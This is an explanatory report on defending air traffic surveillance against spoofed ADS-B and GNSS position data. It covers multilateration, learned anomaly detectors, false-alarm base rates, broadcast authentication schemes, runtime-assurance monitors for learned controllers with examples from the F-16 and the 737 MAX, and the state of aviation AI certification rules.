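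Suppose a message reports an aircraft equally far from two receivers, so the signal should reach both at the same time. If the transmitter is actually on the ground, 10 kilometres from one receiver and 50 from the other, the arrival times will differ by 133 microseconds, far more than ordinary timing noise. But a false report will pass this check if it is sent from any point equally far from both receivers. Adding a third receiver rules out most of these points.

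Japanese researchers tried the two-receiver test in a spoofing experiment. ICAO's *Example of ADS-B Position Verification performance* reports that the test detected false positions well and that its false-alarm rate matched the design, so engineers can choose that rate in advance. If timing errors follow a bell curve, a threshold of three standard deviations gives a false alarm in about one test in 370, and a threshold of five gives one in about 1.7 million. The higher threshold also lets larger position errors through.

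Oceans have no radar and nowhere to put ground receivers, so Aireon uses satellites. Its *Independent Estimation of Aircraft Positions* (2025) describes how to estimate a position from only two receivers by using a position predicted from the aircraft's earlier movement as an extra measurement. The prediction will help only if the earlier estimates were right. Aireon also has an interest in the method because it sells surveillance data.

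| False report | Comparison with radar | Multilateration |
|---|---|---|
| Invented aircraft | Catches it, unless the attacker also forges radar replies | Catches it if the signal comes from the wrong place |
| Real aircraft with a spoofed GNSS position | Catches errors larger than the tolerance | Catches errors larger than the tolerance |
| False altitude or identity | Usually misses it, because secondary radar takes both from the aircraft | Usually misses it, for the same reason |
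| Missing broadcasts from a real aircraft | Catches it if the radar still detects the aircraft | Catches it if the receivers still pick up its other transponder signals |

Multilateration can also be attacked. SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Secured Surveillance Systems (Single and Composite Systems)* (2022), a specification from the EU's air traffic research partnership, warns that an attacker could spoof a system that only listens for aircraft signals. Also interrogating the aircraft gives more protection. The specification also covers jamming that disrupts the ground stations' GNSS timing. A clock error of one microsecond changes a measured distance by 300 metres, so interference that affects both aircraft and ground stations could weaken the check just when controllers need it.

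The sensors in this specification report a suspicious track but don't remove it from the controller's screen. That caution makes sense, because hiding a real aircraft by mistake could be worse than showing a false one.

Small drones have fewer ways to check the position reports they receive. GAO found that FAA-approved drone flights beyond the operator's sight rely mostly on ADS-B to avoid other aircraft. Some people it interviewed thought adding other sensors could be safer, but the extra weight also creates problems.

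### Learning what a normal track looks like

A learned detector needs no extra receivers. In the basic version, engineers train a model to predict or reconstruct messages from ordinary flights, then treat a large error as a sign of tampering. Habler and Shabtai did this in *Using LSTM Encoder-Decoder Algorithm for Detecting Anomalous ADS-B Messages* (2017). They altered 70 consecutive messages in real flights from the tracking site Flightradar24, for example by adding random noise or splicing in part of another route.

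Gradual changes are harder to detect. In *New Machine Learning Approaches for Intrusion Detection in ADS-B* (October 2025), Ngamboé, Marrocco and colleagues tested six models on real tracks from the OpenSky Network, a volunteer receiver network. They simulated the attacks by making the recorded data drift further from the true values with each message, altitude by 82 feet, speed by 1.9 knots and heading by 1 degree.

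The two newest models learned to predict normal traffic, then trained on labelled examples of the attacks. One was a transformer, which compares all the messages in a sequence with one another, and the other was an xLSTM, which reads them in order and keeps a running memory. The F1 score in the table combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that were correct.

| Model | Attacks caught | Genuine data wrongly flagged | F1 score |
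|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 81.1% | 51.1% | 69.8% |
| Decision tree | 85.2% | 14.3% | 85.4% |
| Random forest | 89.7% | 11.9% | 88.9% |
| Autoencoder | 90.1% | 1.2% | 89.1% |
| Transformer | 92.6% | 8.7% | 92.0% |
| xLSTM | 98.4% | 1.8% | 98.2% |

The autoencoder's 1.2% false-alarm rate is probably a misprint, because its other scores imply a rate of about 11%. If so, the xLSTM, which caught the most attacks, also raised the fewest false alarms.

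Ngamboé and colleagues also built versions that classify attacks by type. The xLSTM version had an F1 score of 98.9% but took 7.26 seconds to produce a result, while the transformer version scored 94.3% and took 2.1 seconds. A jet flying at 480 knots covers almost a nautical mile in 7.26 seconds. The code wasn't optimised for speed, so this delay may shrink. The study doesn't report a more important delay, which is how long a drift continues before the model first detects it. The data came at ten-second intervals and the models processed 50 messages at a time, or about eight minutes of flight. In two minutes, the altitude drift would reach about 1,000 feet, the usual vertical separation between airliners.

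The attacks may also have been easier to spot than real ones, because each changed only one kind of data. When the false altitude rose 82 feet every ten seconds, a gentle climb of about 490 feet a minute, the aircraft's reported climb rate would still have shown level flight, and a hand-written rule could look for that mismatch. The speed and heading drifts left the latitude and longitude unchanged, so the reported speed or heading no longer matched the positions. GNSS spoofing could shift position, speed and heading together, and the study didn't test a gradual drift in position.

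It did test one attack that the models hadn't trained on, in which the aircraft's speed dropped to zero and its position froze. The F1 score fell to 91.0% for the xLSTM and 83.2% for the transformer. These are respectable scores for a new attack, but a simple minimum-speed check would also catch it, because airliners can't stop in mid-air.

### Attackers who know about the detector

None of the attacks in the 2025 study were adapted to evade the detector. An attacker who knew how it worked could falsify the climb rate along with the altitude, or slow the drift. At a tenth of the original rate, the altitude error would take about 20 minutes to reach 1,000 feet. A slow attack is harder to sustain, though, because the aircraft would fly 160 nautical miles in that time and could leave a ground transmitter's range.

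Some detectors examine the pattern of an aircraft's transmissions instead of its track. *Detecting ADS-B Spoofing Attacks using Deep Neural Networks* (2019) warns that an attacker controls the timing of the false messages and can copy a real transponder's pattern. A malicious aircraft could also use the same make of transponder as the aircraft it imitates. The paper's neural-network detector caught 99.34% of messages from a ground-based attacker, but that result doesn't show how well it would work against an attacker who had studied it and trained to evade it. Ngamboé's doctoral thesis (2025) also concluded that learned detectors are limited against sophisticated or new attacks.

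Multilateration is harder for attackers to adapt to, because even an attacker who knows exactly how it works must still make signals arrive at several receivers at the right times.

### Why nearly every alarm would be false

Suppose a detector monitors 44,000 flights a day, roughly the traffic in the United States, and wrongly flags 0.1% of legitimate flights. It will raise 44 false alarms a day, or 1,320 in 30 days. If one real attack occurs in that time and the detector catches it, only one of the 1,321 alarms will be real.

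In general, the probability that an alarm is real is

dp / (dp + f(1 − p)),

where p is the share of flights under attack, d is the share of attacks that the detector catches and f is the share of honest flights that it flags. Here p is one in 1.32 million. Raising d from 90% to 100% barely changes the result, because almost all of the alarms come from honest flights.

The published detectors have much higher false-alarm rates than 0.1%. The xLSTM that identifies the type of attack wrongly flagged 1.2% of genuine data, which would mean 528 false alarms a day even if it classified each flight only once. Its F1 score is high partly because about three-quarters of the test data contained attacks. The 2019 paper calls its false-alarm rate of 0.43% per message "negligible". At 6.2 messages a second, an aircraft sends about 44,600 messages on a two-hour flight, and a detector with that rate would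 wrongly flag about 190 of them. It would have to combine evidence from many messages before alerting anyone.

At 44 alarms a day, staff would get one about every 33 minutes. If each took ten minutes to investigate, they would spend more than seven hours a day on them. Because almost all the alarms would be false, staff would also learn to expect the next one to be false. The simulator pilots who turned down TCAS after repeated false instructions had reached a similar conclusion. An attacker could exploit this by setting off alarms before the real attack.

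A second check can solve much of this problem if its errors have different causes. Suppose multilateration also wrongly flags 0.1% of legitimate flights, and staff are alerted only when both checks flag a flight. If the errors are independent, 1.32 million flights produce about 1.3 false alarms in 30 days instead of 1,320. If both checks also flag one real attack in that time, each alarm has about a 43% chance of being real, which is high enough to be well worth investigating. However, requiring both checks to agree means missing more attacks. If each check independently catches 95% of attacks, both will flag about 90%.

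Two learned detectors that use the same ADS-B data would help much less. An unusual but genuine track, such as a detour around a storm, might trigger false alarms in both. If the second detector repeated a fifth of the first one's false alarms, 264 would remain. If all the data is consistent with a false position, comparing it won't reveal the falsification, as with falsified meters in a power grid.

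The calculation is also different in places where attacks are common. SkAI counted an average of 163 spoofing cases a day in the Baltic in 2025. If a detector could recognise them, most of its alarms there might be real. Staff would then need to know which flights were in danger more than whether spoofing was happening.

### Signing the broadcasts

To use digital signatures, an aircraft signs its messages with a private key, and receivers check the signatures with a matching public key, which can't produce new ones. An ordinary ADS-B message carries 56 bits of data, but a common type of signature takes 512 bits, so signing one message would require ten more on a radio channel that is already crowded. A secret key shared by everyone would allow shorter authentication codes, but anyone who extracted it from one receiver could imitate any aircraft.

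Ngamboé, Niu and colleagues (2023), in *CABBA*, propose a compromise based on an existing method called TESLA, in which the aircraft reveals each key only after it has stopped using it:

1. Before the flight, the aircraft creates a chain of keys with a one-way function F, so that Kᵢ₋₁ = F(Kᵢ). Anyone can work backwards from Kᵢ to the starting value K₀, but nobody can work forwards to the next key.
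2. During time interval i, the aircraft adds a short code to each message, calculated from the message and a key derived from Kᵢ.
3. After the interval ends, it broadcasts Kᵢ. Receivers check that the key leads back to K₀, then use it to check the messages they have stored.
4. From time to time, the aircraft signs a key with its private key, which links the chain to its identity.

Once Kᵢ is public, an attacker can produce valid codes for interval i, but receivers reject any new message that uses them. This check works only if the receivers' clocks are right. Aircraft normally get the time from GNSS, so an attacker who spoofed GNSS signals to set a receiver's clock back could make it accept forged messages.

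Moskowitz, Fernandez and colleagues (2026) develop this idea into a more detailed design in *ADS-B Authentication*, an informational draft rather than a proposed standard. Each code has 28 bits, so a random guess has about a one in 268 million chance of being right. The aircraft reveals keys every five seconds, and receivers can't verify the roughly 31 messages it sends in between until then. That delay is acceptable for confirming a track but long for a collision warning. One passage of the draft gives the delay as half a second instead, so the design isn't settled.

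Both proposals make room for the codes with phase overlay, which puts extra data in the phase of the existing radio signal. Older receivers ignore the phase and read the message as before. SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Increased Waveform Capacity with Phase Overlay* reports that this raises the useful data in each message from 56 to 204 bits. An earlier scheme without phase overlay would have increased each aircraft's transmissions by about a third. According to Moskowitz and colleagues, the CABBA team tested the overlay on two existing receivers in the laboratory, and both could still read the ordinary messages.

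Distributing the keys may be harder than sending the codes. Every country would have to issue certificates for its aircraft, accept other countries' certificates and cancel any certificate whose key was stolen. A ground station can look up a certificate online, but an aircraft over the ocean may have to store thousands or receive them by radio. Signatures designed to resist quantum computers would make this worse, because the versions standardised so far are too big to send over ADS-B.

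Replacing the equipment will also take a long time. Moskowitz and colleagues expect many modern units could use phase overlay after a software update, but older ones in light aircraft probably couldn't. Until nearly everyone has switched, receivers will have to accept unsigned messages, which an attacker could send. Controllers could reject unsigned messages from aircraft known to sign, but a fake light aircraft with old equipment would still look plausible.

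### Where the standards stand

International standards now allow phase overlay but don't include authentication. Phase overlay is optional in Version 3 of ADS-B, which became applicable on 26 November 2026, according to the Civil Aviation Authority of Fiji's *Adoption of Amendment 92 to Annex 10, Vol IV* (2026).

Researchers from the EU project MITRANO presented authentication to the American and European standards committees for ADS-B in February, when it was still only a concept, according to the minutes from RTCA (2026). The project aims to test a signature and an initial system for distributing keys on laboratory prototypes, according to CORDIS's *Mission Trajectory in ATC and Network Management Operations*.

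ICAO's Surveillance Panel agreed a long list of changes in March 2026. The list includes a correction to phase overlay but nothing on authentication (ICAO, 2026), and the next full meeting is in March 2028. The draft by Moskowitz and colleagues is a working document that expires in February 2027 unless they renew it. In 2023, Ngamboé and colleagues estimated that agreeing a standard and making it mandatory would take at least 5 to 10 years. Counting from 2026, that would mean 2031 to 2036 at the earliest, and replacing old equipment would take longer.

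### A genuine signature on a false position

Even if every aircraft signed its broadcasts, an airliner whose GNSS position had been spoofed would sign the false position, and every receiver would accept the signature as valid.

This limits how much signatures could help against the interference airliners meet today, since there is far more evidence of spoofed GNSS in everyday flying than of forged broadcasts. Signatures could even do harm if designers treated a signed position as verified and gave it more weight than radar.

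Two other proposals deal with GNSS more directly. The committees that met in February discussed a message that aircraft would send to report GNSS interference, but had not agreed on its contents. The message would help only if the aircraft's equipment or crew had noticed the interference. ICAO is also validating a draft standard for authenticating signals from the satellite systems that supplement GPS, according to its *SBAS Authentication Service SARPS*. This could expose some counterfeit signals before they affect the reported position, but it wouldn't by itself authenticate the GPS signals themselves.

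Signatures would be most useful alongside multilateration. If a message has a valid signature but comes from three kilometres south of the position it reports, the aircraft is probably real and its GNSS is wrong, so the controller should warn the crew and guide them by radar. An invalid signature on a signal from a car park probably means that the reported aircraft does not exist.

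## Runtime assurance: a simple safety controller watching a learned one

Some false position reports will get past every check, and a learned controller can make mistakes even with correct data. Engineers can limit the damage by adding simpler software that takes control before a bad decision becomes an accident. This approach, called runtime assurance, has saved lives in fighter aircraft. It depends on the simpler software having good data about the danger, and an attacker may be able to corrupt or block that data.

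### How the Simplex design works

The best-known version is the Simplex architecture. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller that nobody has proved safe, a simple, safe backup controller, and a monitor that switches between them. The architecture was originally meant to let engineers try out new controllers on safety-critical equipment.

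The monitor has to switch while the backup can still prevent an accident. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles an hour, which hasn't hit anything yet but can no longer stop in time. A car at speed v whose brakes slow it at a rate a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. At 20 metres per second, with brakes that slow the car by 8 metres per second every second, that distance is 25 metres, so the monitor must switch to the backup, which brakes, before the car is 25 metres from the wall.

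The recoverable set, R, contains every state from which the backup can keep the system safe from then on. If x is the current state, u the learned controller's order and F(x, u) the predicted state one step later, the switching rule is:

- if F(x, u) is in R, carry out u;
- otherwise, carry out the backup's order.

If the system starts in R, it never leaves, because the monitor accepts an order only if the next state is in R, and the backup's orders keep the system in R by definition. This argument holds however badly the learned controller behaves. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers therefore don't have to repeat the safety proof each time they change that controller.

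But engineers do have to know R, which *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) identifies as the main constraint on safe switching. The monitor switches too late if they overestimate R and interrupts harmless manoeuvres if they underestimate it. They also need a margin for changes in the state between checks. According to *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020), a common method is to calculate this margin from the state's maximum rate of change and the length of a time step. Two jets flying head-on at 480 knots each close by about 0.27 nautical miles a second, so checking every second would require at least that much margin.

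Engineers can calculate R in advance, or the monitor can simulate the backup manoeuvre during operation and check whether it ends safely. A car's manoeuvre might end with the car stopped, but a fixed-wing aircraft has to keep moving, so its manoeuvre might end in a circle it can keep flying without hitting anything.

### The ASTM standard

The standards body ASTM has turned this idea into a set of requirements, mainly for uncrewed aircraft. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), also known as F3269, describes four parts around the unproven controller:

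1. An input manager checks incoming data and passes on what it accepts.
2. A safety monitor watches the controller's orders, the aircraft's behaviour or both.
3. A switch changes the source of the orders when the monitor detects that the aircraft has crossed a trigger threshold.
4. A recovery function keeps the aircraft within its outer safety limits and, if possible, brings it back inside the threshold.

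Designers must account for the whole delay from sensor reading to completed recovery. They may use the system only in conditions where the monitor can detect trouble and a recovery function can deal with it. ASTM also warns against using runtime assurance to make up for a poorly designed controller.

Any defence against falsified data would mostly belong in the input manager. Several of ASTM's example checks detect ordinary faults, such as a compass heading above 360 degrees or a corrupted message. A well-made false position would pass them. The standard also requires consistency checks on all data and suggests comparing redundant sensors, which could catch spoofing if the designer chose sensors that an attacker couldn't falsify together.

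### The F-16's automatic pull-up

The US Air Force has used a similar design on F-16 fighters since 2014, with a pilot in place of the unproven controller. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, continuously predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled its wings level and pulled up at five times the force of gravity. If that path would come within a safety buffer of the terrain on its stored map, the system flies the manoeuvre, then returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is clear.

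In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in a tight turn over Arizona. The aircraft dropped from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while the instructor shouted over the radio for the student to recover. Auto GCAS levelled the wings and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground, according to Hobbs and colleagues.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, while *Auto GCAS*, from the system's developer, Lockheed Martin, counts 12 saves and 13 pilots. Both pages are undated, so their counts may have different cut-off dates. The laboratory estimates that the system can prevent 98% of crashes in which a pilot flies a controllable aircraft into the ground, the cause of 75% of F-16 deaths. The saves are strong evidence that the design works in real emergencies, but they don't show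 how often it failed or pulled up for no reason.

Its designers worried from the start about needless pull-ups. One of them told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. So they ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. They considered a manoeuvre justified only if it began with less than 1.5 seconds left to avoid the ground.

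Preventing ground collisions is also unusually well suited to runtime assurance because the ground doesn't move, the map is on board, and one simple manoeuvre usually works. Avoiding another aircraft is harder. Hobbs and colleagues describe a related system that has to know where the other aircraft is and choose among nine manoeuvres.

Even Auto GCAS needs the aircraft's position to use the map. Its requirements forbid an automatic pull-up when a supporting system has failed, which is sensible because the pilot can normally still fly. But the system might not detect a convincing false position as a failure. False GNSS data has already set off terrain warnings on airliners, and on an aircraft that pulled up automatically, the same error could also trigger the manoeuvre.

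### Flight tests with learned controllers

The U.S. Air Force is testing learned controllers in the X-62A, a modified F-16. An AI agent used live infrared data to fly 27 intercepts across eight flights, according to DefenseScoop (2026). Infrared sensors detect heat, so they don't depend on anything the target broadcasts. In another series of flights in April 2026, the Air Force tested safety rules that stop autonomous software from exceeding limits its users set.

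The X-62A also carries test pilots who can disengage the agent, according to The Aviationist (2026). These safeguards let the Air Force fly immature software with little danger to the crew, which is close to the original purpose of Simplex. The rules guard against bad commands from the agent, but they could still fail if the aircraft's own sensors were wrong.

*Learning When to Act* (2026) shows how designers can reserve enough motor force for the backup controller. Its monitor predicts an angle one step ahead and overrides the learned controller if that angle would pass a threshold. The threshold is below the angle at which the backup would need more force than the motors can supply. For example, if the backup needs 2 units of force per degree and the motors can supply 20, the backup has to take over before the angle reaches 10 degrees.

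### When the monitor reads the same false position

Suppose a learned controller must keep aircraft 5 nautical miles apart, and a monitor switches to a backup controller when the distance falls below 6. Two aircraft are actually 4 miles apart, but a spoofed position for one makes the distance appear to be 7. Because 7 is above the threshold, the monitor does not intervene. The learned controller uses the same position reports and also detects no conflict. The aircraft have already lost separation, but the backup never runs, even if it is perfectly designed.

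The proof behind Simplex doesn't cover manipulated inputs because it assumes that the monitor has access to the true state. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the original design protects only against faults in the complex controller.

Raising the threshold would help if the error had a known limit. The monitor in this example allows 1 mile for the backup to act. If the reports could overstate the distance by up to 3 miles, the threshold would have to be 5 + 1 + 3 = 9 miles. That would protect the two aircraft, but far fewer aircraft would fit in the same airspace, because a circle with a 9-mile radius covers 2.25 times the area of one with a 6-mile radius. No practical threshold would cover an error of 300 kilometres, like the one over Estonia.

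(One mile is also too little for many honest encounters. Aircraft converging at 60 knots take a minute to use it up, but two jets meeting head-on take less than four seconds. A real monitor would have to consider closing speed as well as distance.)

A second source of data gives the monitor something to compare. In each row below, one reading is false and the others are correct.

| True distance | Readings | Intervene if the lowest is below 6 | Intervene if the middle one is below 6 |
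|---|---|---|---|
| 4 miles | 7, 4 | Intervenes correctly | No middle reading |
| 7 miles | 4, 7 | Intervenes needlessly | No middle reading |
| 4 miles | 7, 4, 4 | Intervenes correctly | Intervenes correctly |
| 7 miles | 4, 7, 7 | Intervenes needlessly | Correctly does nothing |

With two sources, the monitor can always act on whichever reading shows more danger. This stops an attacker from hiding a conflict, but lets them trigger the backup whenever they like. A needless turn could create a conflict with a third aircraft. Three sources solve both problems as long as only one is false.

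*Secure Safety Filter* (2025) applies similar reasoning to flight control. It assumes that an attacker can falsify only a limited number of sensors, and finds the states consistent with the readings from each combination of sensors that could be uncompromised. A safety controller could then look for an action that is safe in all of those states. Al-Eryani's *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026) proved, in a model of a mobile phone network, that a monitor needs enough unfalsified measurements to determine the quantities that matter for safety, though not necessarily the whole state.

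The monitor therefore needs at least one measurement of separation that the attacker can't falsify along with the position reports. Primary radar or multilateration with protected clocks would qualify. Secondary radar and cockpit interrogation would be weaker because they rely on transponder replies.

The backup needs good data too. If the other aircraft is on the left but appears on the right, a backup that turns left to avoid it will turn towards it. ASTM requires recovery functions to use only data that the input manager has passed, which doesn't help if the input manager passed the false position. Independent sensing therefore has to detect where the threat is, as well as whether there is one.

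### Overriding the orders or correcting the inputs

*Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (Zongo and Wei, 2026) tested two ways of protecting a learned controller from false position data. In the simulation, about 65 delivery drones followed fixed routes through a city, and the controller could only tell them to speed up, slow down or hold their speed. An attacker made nearby drones appear to be further away and approaching more slowly. Position errors could reach 60 metres along each axis.

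Both methods began by calculating the most dangerous true positions consistent with the reports. The first checked whether the controller's order would reduce the safety margin too quickly over the next second and, if so, replaced the order. The second gave the dangerous positions to the controller as its input and used the order it produced.

Replacing the orders produced no measurable benefit, but correcting the inputs cut near collisions (drones within 100 metres of each other) from an average of 0.24 per run to 0.02.

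| Strength of the falsification | Near collisions per run, no protection | Near collisions per run, corrected inputs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Half | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| Full | 0.67 | 0.08 |

Zongo and Wei think the first method failed because it looked only one second ahead, while the controller had learned to resolve conflicts over many steps. Some overrides probably interrupted a manoeuvre that would have worked. This explanation is convincing, but it doesn't show that Simplex would fail, because the override had neither a complete recovery manoeuvre nor a calculated recoverable set. Zongo and Wei also note that overriding orders can have a formal guarantee, while correcting inputs relies on the learned controller to respond well.

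When nobody was interfering with the inputs, correcting them raised the number of near collisions from about 2 to about 8 per 100 runs, though chance could explain part of so small a difference. The extra caution may also slow traffic, which the study didn't measure.

The method also works only if the position error is limited. At the best setting, it treated two drones as up to 84 metres closer along each axis than reported. If airliners could each be 3 nautical miles from their reported positions, the same method would treat two aircraft reported 11 nautical miles apart as if they were 5 nautical miles apart. The controller would detect conflicts almost everywhere. The method also assumes that headings are correct, so an attacker who could falsify them might defeat it.

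### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes show how dangerous automation can be when it has a lot of authority and relies on one sensor. The software, called MCAS, was ordinary flight-control code, not AI, and neither crash involved an attack.

The MAX has larger engines than the previous 737, mounted higher and further forward. When the nose was high relative to the oncoming air, they made the control column feel lighter than regulations allowed. Boeing added MCAS to correct this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The FAA (2020) describes how one bad reading could cause repeated commands:

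1. A sensor that measures the angle of the oncoming air, known as the angle of attack, gave a reading that was much too high.
2. MCAS pushed the nose down.
3. The pilots used an electric switch to move the stabiliser back.
4. When they released the switch, MCAS reset. Five seconds later, it pushed the nose down again.

Each command moved the stabiliser by a set amount, regardless of how far it had already moved. If, for example, each command moved it 10 units and the pilots undid 6, it would be 20 units out of place after five rounds. Eventually, the pilots couldn't hold the nose up with the control column alone.

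Lion Air Flight 610 crashed in Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Nine days later, the FAA ordered crews to use a revised emergency procedure. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed, killing all 157 on board. The FAA allowed the aircraft to fly again in November 2020, after Boeing changed the software. The last column below covers an attack that the redesign wasn't meant to stop.

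| Original design | Redesign | If someone falsified both sensors |
|---|---|---|
| MCAS used one sensor | It compares two and doesn't act if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees | The check fails if the false readings agree |
| It could activate repeatedly | It activates once each time the angle becomes high | False readings that fell and rose again could trigger it more than once |
| Repeated commands could add up without a safe limit | It stops while the pilots still have enough control to fly normally | The limit still works if the stabiliser's own position reading is correct |

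The limit on authority is the most useful of these changes against an attacker, because it doesn't require anyone to recognise the false reading. Designers could limit a learned air traffic controller in the same way, but they would need to limit both the size of each order and the orders' combined effect. The controller that Li and colleagues trained turns an aircraft by only 5 degrees at a time, but 18 such turns in the same direction would add up to 90 degrees.

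Comparing two sensors was enough for MCAS because the system can switch off when they disagree. Pilots don't need it to fly the aircraft, as Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX* explains. But someone always has to keep aircraft apart, so a learned separation controller can switch off only if something else is ready to take over.

### Wider spacing and stopping departures

Air traffic control has slower, simpler ways to work when its data is poor. Controllers can increase the distance between aircraft to allow for larger position errors, but this immediately reduces capacity. In a line of jets flying at 480 knots, 96 can pass a point each hour if they are 5 nautical miles apart, 48 if they are 10 apart, and 6 if they are ten minutes apart.

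Aircraft already in the air can't spread out immediately. If one jet is 5 miles behind another and slows by 30 knots, it will take ten minutes to fall back to 10 miles. Controllers can separate aircraft sooner by moving them to different altitudes. Altimeters that measure air pressure don't depend on GNSS, so crews can hold those altitudes even when their GNSS positions are wrong.

Stopping departures prevents the problem from growing but doesn't help flights already in the air, of which there were thousands when the ground stop of 13 November began. A traffic light can turn every direction red while engineers look for a fault, and some drones can hover or land. An airliner can circle, but circling uses fuel, and the plane still needs a safe place to circle and then land.

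As with the traffic light's fixed timetable, an attacker could trigger these measures to cause delay. Limiting the response to the affected aircraft or area would reduce the incentive to do this. Switching back too quickly could also be a mistake, since an attacker could keep turning the signal on and off. Auto GCAS keeps control until the aircraft is clear of the ground. An air traffic system could similarly keep the wider spacing until independent data confirmed the aircraft's positions.

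### People taking over

ASTM allows a person to serve as the recovery function, and the calculation then includes the time that person needs. Suppose a controller has to take over 15 aircraft and needs five seconds to check each one. Checking them all takes 75 seconds, during which a jet at 480 knots covers 10 nautical miles, twice the separation minimum. A monitor that alerts the controller when two aircraft are 6 miles apart would often do so too late.

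The MAX crashes are a reason not to assume that trained people will react in time. Flight data showed that neither crew could effectively manage the moving stabiliser and the many other effects of the failed sensor. The second crash came four months after the FAA issued its revised procedure. The FAA then required that safe flight after a foreseeable stabiliser failure not depend on how quickly the crew carried out an emergency procedure. Two fatal accidents can't show how often crews would succeed, but they support the requirement.

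Pilots who received false collision alerts in a simulator eventually recognised the problem, but usually only after obeying several alerts. Controllers do different work with different displays, so these results are only a rough guide to how controllers would perform.

Controllers have handled real GPS failures, which gives some reason for optimism. They guided aircraft by radar around Dallas in 2022 and gave headings to the air ambulance in New Mexico. But they were already separating the traffic themselves, so they knew where each aircraft was going and what they had told it to do. A controller who had been supervising software would have to work that out before taking over, perhaps from a screen that showed false positions. The people who review SMART's plans usually have much more time than that controller would.

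Air traffic providers could test whether a controller can take over safely by making the software fail without warning in a simulator, with false positions on some of the displays. They should run the test at the traffic levels they expect the software to handle, and measure the time until every aircraft is safely separated rather than the time until the controller first responds. If the software lets one controller supervise 30 aircraft but that person can safely separate only 15 without it, taking over won't be a safe fallback. The provider would have to limit traffic to what controllers could handle without the software, giving up much of the capacity it had hoped to gain, or install a second automated system with its own sensors.

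## Certification rules for AI in aviation and other infrastructure

In aviation, regulators usually judge whether tests have produced good enough evidence that controllers can take over from software. But their standard methods are meant for software that people wrote line by line, and most of the rules for trained models are still drafts.

### Why line-by-line checks don't suit a trained model

Developers of aircraft software normally follow DO-178C, an industry standard that regulators accept. They write down what the software must do, then link each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. They also measure how much of the code the tests run, because untested code may contain unintended functions. A related standard covers ground systems.

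Suppose the software must raise an alert when two aircraft are less than 5 miles apart. An inspector can find the line of code that compares the distance with 5 and check that the developers tested it at 4.9, 5.0 and 5.1 miles.

A neural network's code is a short routine that repeatedly multiplies and adds numbers. A handful of test inputs can run every line, so the usual measure of coverage reaches 100% almost immediately and shows very little about how the network behaves. That behaviour comes from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Each ACAS Xu prototype network has about 13,000 weights, and nobody can identify which ones make it advise a right turn when an intruding aircraft is on the left.

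SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) set out what a new standard would need, for ground systems as well as aircraft. More testing alone wouldn't be enough because, as Christensen and colleagues note, no finite set of tests can show that a model is correct across a large range of possible inputs. Formal proofs can show this for some properties, but the proofs for ACAS Xu cover small networks and assume the reported inputs are accurate.

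### What EASA would ask for instead

EASA wants developers to provide evidence about the data and the conditions of use, as well as the code. Developers would first define the operational design domain, the range of conditions in which the model is supposed to work. For an air traffic model, this might include altitudes, speeds, weather and the number of nearby aircraft. Inspectors can check that an output arose in conditions the developer had declared and tested, even though they can't trace it to a written rule. EASA calls the domain a "proxy" for traceability, according to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the agency's latest guidance.

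The work would go roughly as follows:

1. Define the model's task, its requirements and its operational design domain.
2. Collect data that represents the whole domain, and check its quality and labels.
3. Train the model, then test it on data it hasn't seen.
4. Turn the model into software for the real equipment, and check that it still behaves the same way.
5. Monitor its performance in service.

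In the third step, EASA wants a numerical limit on how much worse the model could be in use than in testing. A standard result in statistics gives one. If a model gets a share ê of n independent test cases wrong, its true error rate e satisfies

|e − ê| ≤ √(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

with a probability of at least 1 − δ. For a million test cases and a δ of 5%, the right-hand side is about 0.0014, so the true error rate is probably within 0.14 percentage points of the measured one. But this holds only if the cases in service come from the same mix as the test cases, and an attacker can change that mix.

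EASA also wants evidence that the tests leave no gaps in the domain. It suggests, as one option, dividing the domain into small boxes and checking the data and the model's stability in each, according to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026). Three variables, each split into ten ranges, make 1,000 boxes. The AI air traffic controller that Wang and colleagues attacked reads 20 numbers, so splitting each into ten ranges would make 10²⁰ boxes. Checking a million a second would take about three million years. Engineers could skip the many boxes that describe impossible situations, but they would have to justify each exclusion.

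Even complete coverage of the domain wouldn't reveal a fake aircraft. If its speed and altitude look normal, it falls inside the domain, and the model will respond as it did in testing.

### Where the rules stand in December 2026

EASA sorts AI by how much it leaves to people. At Level 0, it processes information in the background. At Level 1, it helps a person who makes the decisions. At Level 2, it can act automatically while a person oversees it, and at Level 3, it works with little or no human intervention in real time.

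EASA published a proposed set of specifications, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. It followed with more exploratory guidance, Proposed Issue 03 of its AI Concept Paper, in June 2026. SAE and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aviation, are preparing a joint standard, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. The FAA published its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* in 2024.

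| Document | Status | What it covers | Deliberate manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPA 2025-07 | Proposal; comments closed in February 2026 | Levels 1 and 2 | Responds to EU AI Act requirements that include resistance to attack |
| Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Draft guidance; comments closed in August 2026 | All levels, including Level 3 | Includes a security assessment for every application |
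| ARP6983/ED-324 | Draft; due on 31 December 2026 | Machine learning in aircraft and ground systems | Left largely to a separate report, also a draft |
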